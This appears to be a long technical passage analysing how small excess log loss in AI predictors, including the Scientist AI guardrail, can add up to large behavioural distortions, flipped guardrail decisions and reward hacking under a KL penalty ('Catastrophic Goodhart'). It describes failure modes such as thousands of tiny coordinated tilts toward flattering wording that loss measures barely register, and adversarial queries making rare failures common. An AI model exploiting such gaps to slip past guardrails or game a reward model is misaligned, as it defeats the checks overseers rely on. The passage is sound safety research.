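The usual way around these results is to assume that queries are related. Bengio and colleagues require every future variable in a theory to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, which excludes theories in which the laws of nature change next year. A theory that has the wrong mechanism for a future variable is then also wrong about a past one, and past data may provide evidence against it. But this requirement applies to the theories behind the posterior, so a trained network that only approximates the posterior can still treat two queries differently when every plausible theory treats them alike.

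### Estimating the error from pairs of answers

Two independent answers to each question are enough to distinguish coin tosses from fixed answers, because coin tosses agree only half the time while fixed answers always agree. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method for estimating how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones.

They train a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question and let it see the first answer before it predicts the second, which they call cheating. A model that already knows the true probabilities gains nothing from the first answer. If seeing it changes the prediction, the model was missing something. Let q be the model's probability of yes, and q′ its probability of yes after seeing that the first answer was yes. The estimated squared error is

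V = q·(q′ − q).

This works because a calibrated model's answer q is the average of the true probability p over the questions it cannot tell apart. Its probability that both answers are yes, q·q′, is the average of p². Subtracting q² leaves V, the variance of p, which is the mean squared error of q. For the fixed answers, q is 0.5 and q′ is 1, so V is 0.25, which correctly gives an error of 0.5 on every question. If half the questions had a true probability of 0.4 and the rest 0.6, q′ would be 0.52, V would be 0.01, and the error would be 0.1.

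If the pair model is calibrated, the true probability differs from q by √(V/β) or more on at most a fraction β of questions. For example, if V = 0.0001, at most 5 percent of questions with that estimate have an error of 4.5 percentage points or more.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. They also made a harder version with extra labels and scrambled images. For comparison, they estimated the error from the disagreement among eight separately trained networks.

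| Method | Estimated squared error | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best pair-trained network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks disagreed no more on the harder version, even though their error nearly tripled, because the added error was one they shared.

The method also works on text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of pi, with early digits appearing more often in training. When asked about the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, the model assigned a probability of 0.8 percent to the reply "Sure, that's six." Given that reply as a first answer, it assigned the same reply a probability of 3.2 percent. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a confidence of 0.25. For a calibrated model, the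 share of false statements is at most one minus the average confidence, and the measured share was generally slightly below this limit. In rare cases, the model sampled a malformed first answer and the confidence was 10,000 or more, although it should never exceed 1.

This does not solve the problem of rare queries. Johnson and colleagues say the failure rate β is an aggregate over questions, not a probability for any particular one. The guarantee also assumes the pair model is calibrated. Training ensures this only on average, so the error estimate could be wrong on a rare class of queries.

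For yes-or-no questions, developers can drop this assumption by using a separate set of answer pairs. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the product (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) has expected value exactly (p − q)², so its average estimates the mean squared error of any predictor. But if the true probability of harm is 1 percent and the predictor gives 0.01 percent, nearly all the evidence comes from pairs in which both answers are harmful, and only one pair in 10,000 is like that. If the class makes up one query in a million, developers would need about 10 billion random pairs to see one.

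Many safety questions also have no second, independent answer because they concern events that happen only once. A particular release, for example, either causes harm or doesn't. Pairing it with a similar release would require assuming that both had the same probability of causing harm.

A predictor can also express its uncertainty by reporting a distribution over possible probabilities. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) points out that calibrating the mean of these distributions is not enough. Suppose a predictor reports a mean of 30 percent, half the time with a narrow range and half the time with a wide one. If harm follows 20 percent of the narrow reports and 40 percent of the wide ones, the 30 percent figure matches the overall rate but is wrong for each type of report. The paper therefore proposes checking calibration separately for each reported distribution.

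### Epistemic caution

For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues focus on one kind of error, which is confidence that the posterior does not share. They choose a level ρ between 0 and 1 and count an answer as a failure if

- Q is below ρ/2 while the posterior probability is above ρ, or
- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior probability is below 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 0.02, a Predictor fails on a query if it gives a statement a probability below 1 percent when the posterior gives that statement more than 2 percent. A Predictor is ρ-epistemically cautious if the share of deployment queries on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues. For a Predictor with a fixed amount of training, the paper's test is instead whether this share is below some tolerated level.

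Whether an underestimate counts as a failure depends on ρ. A Predictor that outputs 0.01 percent when the posterior probability is 1 percent fails at ρ = 0.005, but not at ρ = 0.02, because the posterior probability is below 2 percent. Designers would have to choose a ρ small enough for the risks their guardrail is supposed to catch.

The proof that the Predictor becomes cautious is short and depends almost entirely on the convergence assumption behind the limit result. Every failure requires Q to differ from the posterior by more than ρ/2, and the assumption already implies that the share of deployment queries with errors that large goes to zero.

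After finite training, the excess loss ε limits how often failures can occur, provided J is average log loss and deployment queries follow the training distribution. A failure at ρ = 0.02 has an excess loss of at least kl(0.02‖0.01) = 0.0039 nats, so at most a share ε/0.0039 of queries can be such failures. That is 26 percent for ε = 0.001 and 2.6 percent for ε = 0.0001. At ρ = 0.2, each failure has an excess loss of at least 0.044 nats, so the limit for ε = 0.001 is 2.3 percent. A residual loss that looks tiny on a training curve therefore allows frequent overconfidence about small risks.

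Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it in a new regime. They again propose a conservative margin. If the Predictor's error is at most half a percentage point on all but a small share of queries, a guardrail meant to keep risk below 2 percent could require an estimated risk below 1.5 percent before releasing an answer. On the remaining queries the error can be any size, so no fixed margin is sure to be enough.

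How much those queries matter depends on how often people ask them. If a system fails on one deployment query in a million, it will fail about a thousand times in a billion queries. Someone who searches for such queries could make them far more common. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their argument.

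## What happens when small errors add up over a long text?

A language model makes a new prediction at every token, so an excess loss that looks negligible per token can add up over a long text.

### From tokens to whole texts

A predictor of the next token also gives a probability to any whole text, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. Write y₁ to y_T for the tokens and y_<t for everything before position t. Then

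P(y₁ … y_T) = P(y₁)·P(y₂|y₁)· … ·P(y_T|y_<T),

and Q factors in the same way. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so ln(P/Q) for the text is the sum of ln(P/Q) over its tokens. Now average over the texts that P produces. For any given opening y_<t, the t-th term averages to the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. This gives the chain rule:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ E[ KL(P(·|y_<t)‖Q(·|y_<t)) ], summed over all positions t,

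where E is the average over openings that P produces. The equality is exact. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, therefore treat ordinary next-token training as minimizing the divergence between whole texts.

At an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a total excess of 10 nats. Pinsker's upper limit on the total variation distance reaches 1, the largest possible distance, at 200 tokens, so it rules nothing out for longer texts. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit at 1,000 tokens is 0.99998. If the distance were that large, some test could tell nearly every text by the model from a text by the ideal predictor.

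A large total excess loss over a long text allows a large difference in behavior but does not imply one. Suppose two options are equally likely at every token, and one predictor gives the first option 57 percent instead of 50. This adds 0.01 nats of excess loss per token. A second predictor is perfect except on the one prompt in a hundred that is in Welsh, where its excess loss is 1 nat per token. Both predictors average 0.01 nats of excess loss per token.

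| Tokens | Total excess (nats) | Limit on the distance | Actual distance, tilted choices | Actual distance, bad Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | at most 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 | at most 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99998 | 0.97 | at most 0.01 |

The Welsh texts may be terrible, but 99 percent of users would never see one.

### Ten thousand small tilts

Errors far smaller than seven percentage points can also matter if they all push the same way. Suppose a long report has 10,000 places where two wordings are equally likely, one slightly flattering to a product and the other slightly unflattering. A predictor gives the flattering wording 51 percent each time. The excess loss at each place is

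−½·ln(4 × 0.51 × 0.49) = 0.0002 nats,

or 2 nats for the whole report. The expected number of flattering wordings rises from 5,000 to 5,100. The standard deviation of that number is √(10,000 × 0.25) = 50, so the shift is two standard deviations. The chance of more than 5,050 flattering wordings goes from 16 percent to 84 percent.

If the probability of one option in each of n 50/50 choices rises by a small amount d, the total excess loss is about 2d²n nats, and the expected number of times that option is chosen rises by 2d√n standard deviations. The shift in standard deviations is therefore √(2 × total excess loss), regardless of how many choices share that excess. For example, a million choices at 50.1 percent add up to 2 nats of excess loss and a shift of two standard deviations, though each choice adds only 0.000002 nats.

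If half the tilts flattered the product and half did the opposite, the total excess would still be 2 nats but the expected count would not move. Log loss registers the size of the tilts and not whether they line up with anything a reader cares about. (Whether a predictor would ever line them up on purpose is a separate question.)

Someone who knows what to count can remove the shift. Suppose a number computed from each text has a different average in the model's texts than in real ones. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved that a one-parameter correction removes the difference and lowers the total loss by at least the squared difference divided by twice the variance. For the flattering wordings, this is 100²/(2 × 2,500) = 2 nats, the entire excess. But the correction reweights whole texts, which usually takes too much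 computation, and developers would first have to think of counting flattering wordings.

### The limit for a whole conversation

The chain rule also covers conversations. A user responds to the same words in the same way whichever predictor wrote them, so P and Q give each reply the same probability, and only the predictor's own tokens add to the total.

The total excess loss over a conversation limits how much the probability of any outcome can change. If an outcome has probability p when the ideal predictor generates the replies and q when the actual one does, then kl(p‖q) is at most the total excess, by the data processing inequality. The bound is the same whether the excess comes from a large error at one token or small errors at 10,000. The outcome can be anything that depends on the predictor only through the conversation, including something the user does a year later.

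Take a harm that would follow 1 percent of conversations with the ideal predictor.

| Total excess over the conversation (nats) | Highest possible probability of the harm |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 10 | 99.996% |

Shifting the odds of 50/50 choices independently doesn't reach these maxima. With a total of 2 nats, such shifts could raise the probability of a harmful outcome from 1 percent to about 37 percent. Reaching 87 percent would require the change at each token to depend on how likely the harm had become by that point in the text.

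To guarantee that the harm stays below 2 percent over a conversation of 1,000 tokens, developers would need an average excess loss of about 0.000003 nats per token. Current models are far above this. The best web-text model has an estimated excess of 0.016 nats per byte, which adds up to 48 nats over a page of 3,000 bytes, so its loss puts practically no limit on how far a page of its writing can differ from human writing.

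### When a model reads its own output

During training, a model predicts each token from the human text before it. When the model writes, it continues its own earlier tokens, which may include mistakes that no human text contains. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

The limit on whole texts still holds despite the mismatch. It compares the model's complete texts with the ideal predictor's, even though its loss term is averaged only over openings of the ideal predictor's texts. The loss does not constrain how the model continues once its own text no longer resembles those openings.

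Suppose a model predicts human text perfectly except that each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being garbled, and after one garbled token it writes only garbage. Human text has no garbled tokens, so the model's total excess loss over 1,000 tokens of human text is 0.1 nats. When the model writes 1,000-token texts itself, about 9.5 percent of them contain garbage, and the average text has 48 garbage tokens. A model that recovered immediately after each garbled token would have the same log loss but average 0.1 garbled tokens per text. For the model that never recovers, doubling the length to 2,000 tokens raises the average to 187 garbage tokens, almost four times as many.

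Researchers can measure this effect directly when a small model learns from a larger one, because they know the larger model's probabilities. *DistillLens* (2026) adds up the small model's divergence from its teacher along texts the small model writes, then compares the sum with what it would be if the teacher had written the text before each prediction. The percentage by which the first sum exceeds the second is the part due to exposure bias.

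Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so Braverman and colleagues measured entropy instead, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token. If a model's texts resembled human ones, its entropy while writing should stay close to its loss on human text. GPT-2's loss was 3.17 nats per token (a perplexity of 23.7), but its entropy rose to 4.11 nats (a perplexity of 61.2) as it wrote. Entropy also rose in the three other models they tested, with the smallest increase from a perplexity of 28.1 to 34.7.

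They also proved that a low loss cannot rule this out. Their limit on the drift is roughly √(2 × total excess) times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The entropy of a token can never exceed that logarithm, so the limit rules nothing out once the total excess passes half a nat. Suppose a model imitated human text perfectly in seven texts out of eight and wrote uniformly random tokens in the eighth. Its average entropy would rise by about as much as GPT-2's, but the total excess would be only 0.13 nats per text, however long the texts were.

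Later models still drift. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested four families of models, with up to 72 billion parameters, by having them continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their own continuations kept rising. Going by the typical fitted exponents, a model ten times larger drifts only about 11 percent less on prose and half as much on code.

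Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens are responsible. In their simplified account, a model derails when it emits a token that appeared only once in its training data. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of emitting such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For code they measured α at about 1.5, so cutting the chance tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. For prose α is close to 1, and more data barely helps. The measured exponents roughly agree with this account, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

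These results are for base models. Deployed assistants write long coherent texts partly because developers sharpen the probabilities when sampling or train the models further on instructions. Cao and colleagues found that both methods lower the entropy but raise the log loss on human text, and that the largest instruction-tuned models now have too little entropy rather than too much. They also proved that lowering the probability of tokens likely to lead to high entropy later could, in principle, remove the drift without raising the loss. Their procedure is impractical at scale because it needs a separate trained predictor for every position and every candidate token.

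A Scientist AI Predictor returns one probability per query, so its small errors would add up only if someone fed its answers back into later contexts.

### Growth of error with length

Robotics researchers knew about this problem long before language models existed. In behavior cloning, they record an expert, such as a human driver, and train a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. When the network drives, a small steering error can take the car to a part of the road the expert never visited.

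Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set out the older analysis. Suppose the network errs on a share e of the expert's steps, and each step of a task with H steps can earn up to one point. The first error can come at any step and can lose all the remaining points. The expected loss can then be of order e·H², the same quadratic growth as with the garbled tokens. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell constructed a problem with only three states in which the loss does grow this way. Longer demonstrations do not necessarily lower e, because the steps within one demonstration are not independent.

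Foster and colleagues showed that training on log loss can avoid the quadratic growth, under two main assumptions. The set of models that training chooses from must contain the expert, and it must not grow with the length of the task, which is plausible if the same parameters serve every step, as in a language model. With n demonstrations and M candidate models, the best-fitting candidate then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

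squared Hellinger distance between whole sequences ≤ 2·ln(M/δ)/n.

The length H does not appear. Each demonstration counts as one sample from the distribution over whole sequences, and a longer sequence gives more evidence against a wrong candidate.

If the expert is deterministic, the chance that the learned model makes any mistake is at most four times this bound. With 1,000 candidates, 100,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, that chance is below 0.1 percent, whether the text has 100 steps or 100,000. The proof avoids unfamiliar situations by considering only the first disagreement. Until then the expert and the model have made the same choices, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is choosing the steps. If every step can earn a point, the expected number of points lost now grows in proportion to H instead of H².

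The guarantee is weaker for experts that aren't deterministic, such as human writers. If a text gets a single quality score between 0 and 1, length still doesn't matter, but the error can shrink only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. If every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the length, H².

In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitators did not get worse as the tasks got longer, but they did when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this decline to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. The assumption that the set of models stays the same size can therefore fail just because the task is longer.

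Unlike the Hellinger distance, the total excess loss can grow in proportion to length even when the models share parameters and include the target. Xu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of training texts. Their result is compatible with the Hellinger result because a small share of texts can account for most of the excess, as in the Welsh example and the graph experiment by Chen and colleagues.

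### When no available model matches the target

The assumption that the candidates include the target is doubtful in practice, because no language model is likely to represent human writing exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that without this assumption, training on log loss can pick a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the target is about H times that of the best candidate.

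*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how with a small example. Each text is a string of H digits, each either 0 or 1. One text in H is special and contains only 1s. In the rest, the ordinary texts, each digit is a fair coin toss. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1, and it sets the log-odds of a 1 to θ in special texts and to θ/√H in ordinary ones. For H = 10,000, the extreme settings θ = 0 and θ = 1 compare as follows.

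| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess from special texts (nats) | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Average excess from ordinary texts (nats) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Total (nats) | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Distance from the target on ordinary texts | 0 | 0.20 |

With θ = 0, the model is perfect on all but one text in 10,000. Training on log loss still ends at θ = 1, because these rare special texts each have an excess loss of thousands of nats, and θ = 1 cuts it by more than half. The model still can't write the special texts correctly, and in ordinary texts it now gives every 1 a probability of 50.25 percent. As a result, 10,000 small errors all favor 1s, though not because of any goal. More data or better optimization would not help, and exposure bias is not a cause.

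Xu and colleagues call this amplification an artifact of measuring error in Hellinger distance. It disappears when error is measured in KL divergence, because with enough data log loss finds a model about as good as the best candidate. They are right, but a user of this model would notice the changed ordinary texts, not the KL divergence. The example is consistent with the limit for whole texts, since its total excess loss is 0.44 nats and Pinsker's inequality then permits a total variation distance of up to 0.47. A much smaller total would have ruled the effect out.

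Changing the loss for each token does not fully solve the problem, because Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that fits the positions one after another can produce the same amplification. But in their construction the best candidate's error is only 2^(−H), so even H times that error is negligible for long texts. They also showed that a method that compares candidates on whole texts keeps the amplification constant, but it is impractical because it has to search over pairs of models. For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient method whose amplification grows only with √H. They proved that no efficient method that returns a single model from the class can do substantially better in general, assuming that randomized algorithms cannot quickly solve NP-complete problems.

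### Do errors compound exponentially?

A popular argument holds that language models must fail on long outputs. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made it in a talk at New York University. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, his slide, "assuming independence of errors", gave the probability that an n-token answer is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance that a token leaves the set of correct answers. If e is 1 percent, a 100-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being correct.

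Log loss gives almost the same figure, but as a lower bound. If human texts are always correct, the earlier limit on invalid outputs applies to whole texts, and the share of correct texts is at least e^(−total excess loss), where this e is the base of natural logarithms. At an excess of 0.01 nats per token, the minimum share for 100-token texts is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. LeCun's formula describes a model whose entire excess loss comes from fatal errors. A model that writes "big" slightly too often where people write "large" also has excess loss, but its answers are no less correct.

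Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* also assumes no repair in its model of text generation. Suppose instead that errors can be repaired, and that each token has a 1 percent chance of derailing a correct text and a 10 percent chance of bringing a derailed one back. The chance of a text without any error still falls exponentially, but the chance that the text is on track at the end levels off at about 91 percent.

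*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that only a small share of tokens carry the meaning of a long text, citing an estimate that about 9 percent depend on distant context. This objection is weaker because success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. If an error matters at only one token in ten, the decay is ten times slower, and with a 1 percent error rate per token, a text of 100 tokens is correct 90 percent of the time instead of 37.

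Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the first two assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then showed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, a model would have a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 turns without an error. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

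The models' error rate rose over the course of the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers and varied how many wrong totals it contained. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness. The exponential formula was too optimistic for models with this weakness. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have it, even when every earlier total was wrong. When all the words were given in one turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions with at least 80 percent accuracy. At a constant error rate, that would be about one mistake in 9,750 steps.

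Evidence from longer tasks is harder to interpret. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by a fixed amount. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 1 per hour on half of all tasks and 0.1 per hour on the other half. Its success rate is 64 percent on one-hour tasks and 18 percent on ten-hour tasks, whereas a constant rate fitted to the one-hour tasks would predict 1 percent on the ten-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to decline as a task goes on, although it is constant within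 every task.

Errors can grow exponentially in some forms of robot control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, even in settings that look harmless, an imitator's eventual error can exceed its error on the expert's own path by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. A position error of one millimeter that grows by 10 percent per step exceeds 13 meters after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that the guarantees for log loss don't help here because they require the imitator to be close to the expert in distances such as total variation. If an expert always steers by exactly 3.2 degrees and the imitator always steers by 3.2001, the total variation distance between them is already 1, the maximum.

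## How much can a small distortion change a decision?

People use probabilities to choose between options, so a distorted probability matters mainly if it leads to a worse choice. Suppose the possible outcomes differ in value by at most B, and the predictor's distribution P is within a total variation distance δ of the target Q. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) proves that the distortion then changes the expected value of any option by at most Bδ. The change is Σ (P(y) − Q(y))·v(y), where v(y) is the value of outcome y. Subtracting the midpoint of the range from every value leaves this sum the same, because P and Q both add up to 1. Every value then lies within B/2 of zero, so the sum is at most B/2 times Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, which is Bδ.

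A user who picks the option that looks best under the predictor loses at most 2Bδ on average, because the predictor can overrate the chosen option by Bδ and underrate the best one by the same amount. For example, suppose a user can bet on either of two teams and gets $100 if that team wins. One team has a 55 percent chance, but the predictor puts it just under 50, so the user bets on the other team and gets $45 on average instead of $55. Here B is $100 and δ is about 0.05, so the $10 loss is about the maximum, 2Bδ.

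By Pinsker's inequality, an excess loss of ε can cause damage of at most B√(2ε), where B is the cost of the worst outcome. For ε = 0.0001, this limit is 1.4 percent of B, which is $1.40 on a $100 bet and $14 billion if the worst outcome costs $1 trillion.

### Decisions at a threshold

A guardrail turns a probability into a yes or a no, so a tiny error can flip its decision. Suppose it blocks answers with a risk of 1 percent or more. The true risk is 1.1 percent and the predictor reports 0.9. The excess loss is

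0.011·ln(0.011/0.009) + 0.989·ln(0.989/0.991) = 0.0002 nats,

and the guardrail releases an answer it should have blocked.

The cost of this flip depends on the stakes. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses a standard model in which a system either sends an answer for human review, at a cost C, or releases it and pays L if the answer is faulty. Releasing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of a fault, so review is cheaper when p is above C/L. If review costs $10,000 and releasing a faulty answer costs $1 million, the threshold is 1 percent. If the decision flips to release when the true risk is 1.1 percent, the average cost is $11,000 instead of $10,000. The extra $1,000 is 0.1 percent of the $1 million harm.

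In general, a decision on the wrong side of a threshold c loses |p − c| times L. An error that doesn't cross the threshold loses nothing, however large. A predictor must report less than 1 percent to get an answer past the 1 percent guardrail, so its excess loss is at least kl(p‖0.01).

| True risk | Smallest excess loss that gets the answer released (nats) | Expected loss from releasing it |
|---|---|---|
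| 1.1% | 0.00005 | $1,000 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | $10,000 |
| 10% | 0.14 | $90,000 |
| 50% | 1.6 | $490,000 |

Tiny distortions can cause only cheap mistakes here. The same relation limits the average cost, if users ask questions in the same proportions as in training. With an average excess loss of 0.001 nats, wrong decisions cost at most about $4,800 per query. Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of $22,400, which is useless, because blocking every answer never loses more than $10,000 per query. Even $4,800 is nearly half of that, so 0.001 nats is not a small excess for this guardrail. (These figures price each mistake separately. Many flips that all served one harm could cost far more than their sum.)

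The reassurance depends on the threshold matching the stakes. If the harm actually costs $100 million, the threshold should have been 0.01 percent, and releasing the answer with a 1.1 percent risk has an expected loss of $1.09 million. Most of that loss comes from the threshold rather than the distortion, because a guardrail with perfect probabilities and the same 1 percent threshold would still release an answer with a 0.9 percent risk, for an expected loss of $890,000.

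The Scientist AI guardrail uses no cost ratio, only a limit, α, on the rise in the log-odds of harm. A rise of 0.69, which roughly doubles a small risk, adds about ten thousand times as much expected harm when the starting risk is 1 percent as when it is one in a million. No single α can match the stakes at both starting points, so flipping a decision near α may have minor or very serious consequences.

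### Log loss as an average over decisions

Log loss is directly related to the cost of wrong decisions. Keep the target p fixed and differentiate the binary divergence with respect to the answer q:

d/dq kl(p‖q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p)/(q(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero at q = p, so integrating this slope from p to q recovers it:

kl(p‖q) = ∫ |p − c|/(c(1 − c)) dc, over all c between p and q.

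Here c can be read as a decision-maker's threshold. The predictor misleads exactly those decision-makers whose thresholds lie between p and q, and each of them loses a fraction |p − c| of the harm. Excess log loss is the integral of these losses over all possible thresholds, weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)). Tammet and colleagues also confirmed this identity numerically. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for total log loss and traces it to 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues.

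The weight gives equal intervals of log-odds equal weight, because dc/(c(1 − c)) is the change in log-odds when the threshold moves by dc. Thresholds between 0.1 and 1 percent therefore get slightly more weight than thresholds between 10 and 50 percent. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the range from 10 to 50 percent gets 44 times as much weight as the range from 0.1 to 1 percent.

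The excess loss is therefore the change in the answer's log-odds multiplied by the average loss of the decision-makers it misled. Answering 0.9 percent instead of 1.1 percent moves the log-odds by 0.203, and the misled decision-makers lose an average of 0.00103 of the harm, so the excess loss is 0.0002 nats. Answering 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent moves the log-odds by 4.6, and they lose an average of 0.008 of the harm, which gives 0.036 nats.

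Log loss puts a lot of weight on extreme thresholds, yet it rises very little when a catastrophe is underrated, because |p − c| is a fraction of the harm. If the target probability is one in a million, an underestimate can add at most a millionth of the harm to the expected loss. That can still far exceed the cost of prevention. A millionth of a trillion dollars is $1 million, so someone who ignored a risk they could have removed for $1,000 would have an expected loss of about a thousand times that cost.

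In an experiment by Tammet and colleagues, the effect of a distortion on decisions depended on the threshold. They simulated two sources with independent evidence about one question and combined their probabilities using rules that were wrong for independent evidence. Two kinds of averaging had excess losses of about 0.05 and 0.06 nats. Neither led to any extra expense when review cost half as much as a fault. When review cost a fifth as much, a wrong rule raised the avoidable expense from 0.165 to 0.182 of the cost of a fault.

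Medical statisticians have criticized the Brier score for averaging over all thresholds, including many that nobody uses. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range, such as 5 to 20 percent for a biopsy. A developer could test a guardrail's predictor in the same way on thresholds from 0.1 to 2 percent. But such a score could not be the whole training objective of a Scientist AI. Answers of 3 percent and 30 percent are both above every threshold in that range, so they would lead to the same decisions and score the same, and the optimum would not be unique. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes the same point about scores based on a single threshold.

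### What a low log loss implies for other losses

Any smooth loss with its minimum at the true probability has the same decomposition, with some other weight w(c) in place of 1/(c(1 − c)). This gives a short route to a theorem of Painsky and Wornell. If such a loss is also convex in the answer, then c·w(c) never falls as c rises and (1 − c)·w(c) never rises. So w(c) is at most w(½)/(2c) below one half, and at most w(½)/(2(1 − c)) above it. Both are at most w(½)/2 times the weight that log loss uses, and integrating over the thresholds gives

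excess under the other loss ≤ ½·w(½)·kl(p‖q).

A developer who doesn't know which decisions users will face therefore has a good reason to train on log loss. The theorem doesn't apply to a decision at one known threshold, which the table above covers, because the loss there jumps instead of changing smoothly.

Doing well on other losses does not guarantee a low log loss. Painsky and Wornell examined 33,134 Australian rain forecasts. The forecasts did well on the Brier score and on decisions at a 35 percent threshold, but some assigned rain zero probability on days when it rained, which made the log loss infinite. Painsky and Wornell then adjusted the forecasts with a simple formula they had fitted to earlier data by minimizing log loss. The log loss fell to 0.234 nats, and the other two scores hardly changed.

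### Stakes without a limit

All the limits in dollars assumed a maximum amount of money that could be lost. Without that maximum, any positive excess loss allows an arbitrarily large change in expected value if the stake is large enough. As with invalid outputs, moving a small probability δ onto a practically impossible outcome adds only about δ nats of excess loss but changes the expected value by δ times the stake. If δ is one in a million and the stake is a trillion dollars, the expected value changes by $1 million for an excess loss of about 0.000001 nats.

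Underestimating the probability of a disaster adds almost as little training loss. If the target assigns a trillion-dollar loss a probability of one in a million and the predictor assigns it a hundredth of that, the excess training loss is 0.0000036 nats. Under the predictor's probability, the expected financial loss is $10,000 instead of $1 million.

The change in expected value is again limited if extreme values are rare enough. Xu proves that it is at most σ√(2ε) if the values are subgaussian under the predictor, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For profits with σ = $1 million and an excess ε of 0.0001 nats, this limit is about $14,000. Values confined to a range of width B satisfy the condition with σ = B/2, which gives the same limit as Pinsker's inequality.

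### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Developers often train language models to earn a high reward from a second model that predicts human ratings. Because those predictions contain errors, the developers also penalize the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely.

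The direction of the divergence matters here. The altered distribution comes first in the penalty, KL(trained‖base), but second in excess log loss, KL(target‖predictor).

Their result requires a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−sx) with s > 0. If rewards under the base model are heavy-tailed, then for any M and any ε > 0, some other distribution has an average reward above M and a divergence from the base below ε. One can construct it by raising the total probability of rewards above some high level t to b/t, for some constant b, and scaling down all other probabilities. The boosted rewards all exceed t, so the average rises by roughly b or more. The divergence is roughly (b/t)·ln(1/Pr(reward > t)) or less, which shrinks to zero as t grows because the tail is heavy.

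Suppose the base model gets a reward above x with probability 1/x³. Increasing the probability of a reward above one million to 0.0001 raises the average reward by 150, with a divergence from the base model of 0.003 nats. Increasing the probability of a reward above one billion to 0.0000001 also raises the average by 150, but the divergence is only 0.0000045 nats. If the base model's probability of exceeding x were e^(−x), both changes would have a divergence of about 100 nats. With a light tail like this one, the average reward must approach the base model's as the divergence goes to zero.

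Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the reward is the text's true quality plus an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed, a model can have an enormous average reward while staying extremely close to the base model and writing no better than it. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty improves quality without limit. They concede that quality and error don't seem to be independent in practice.

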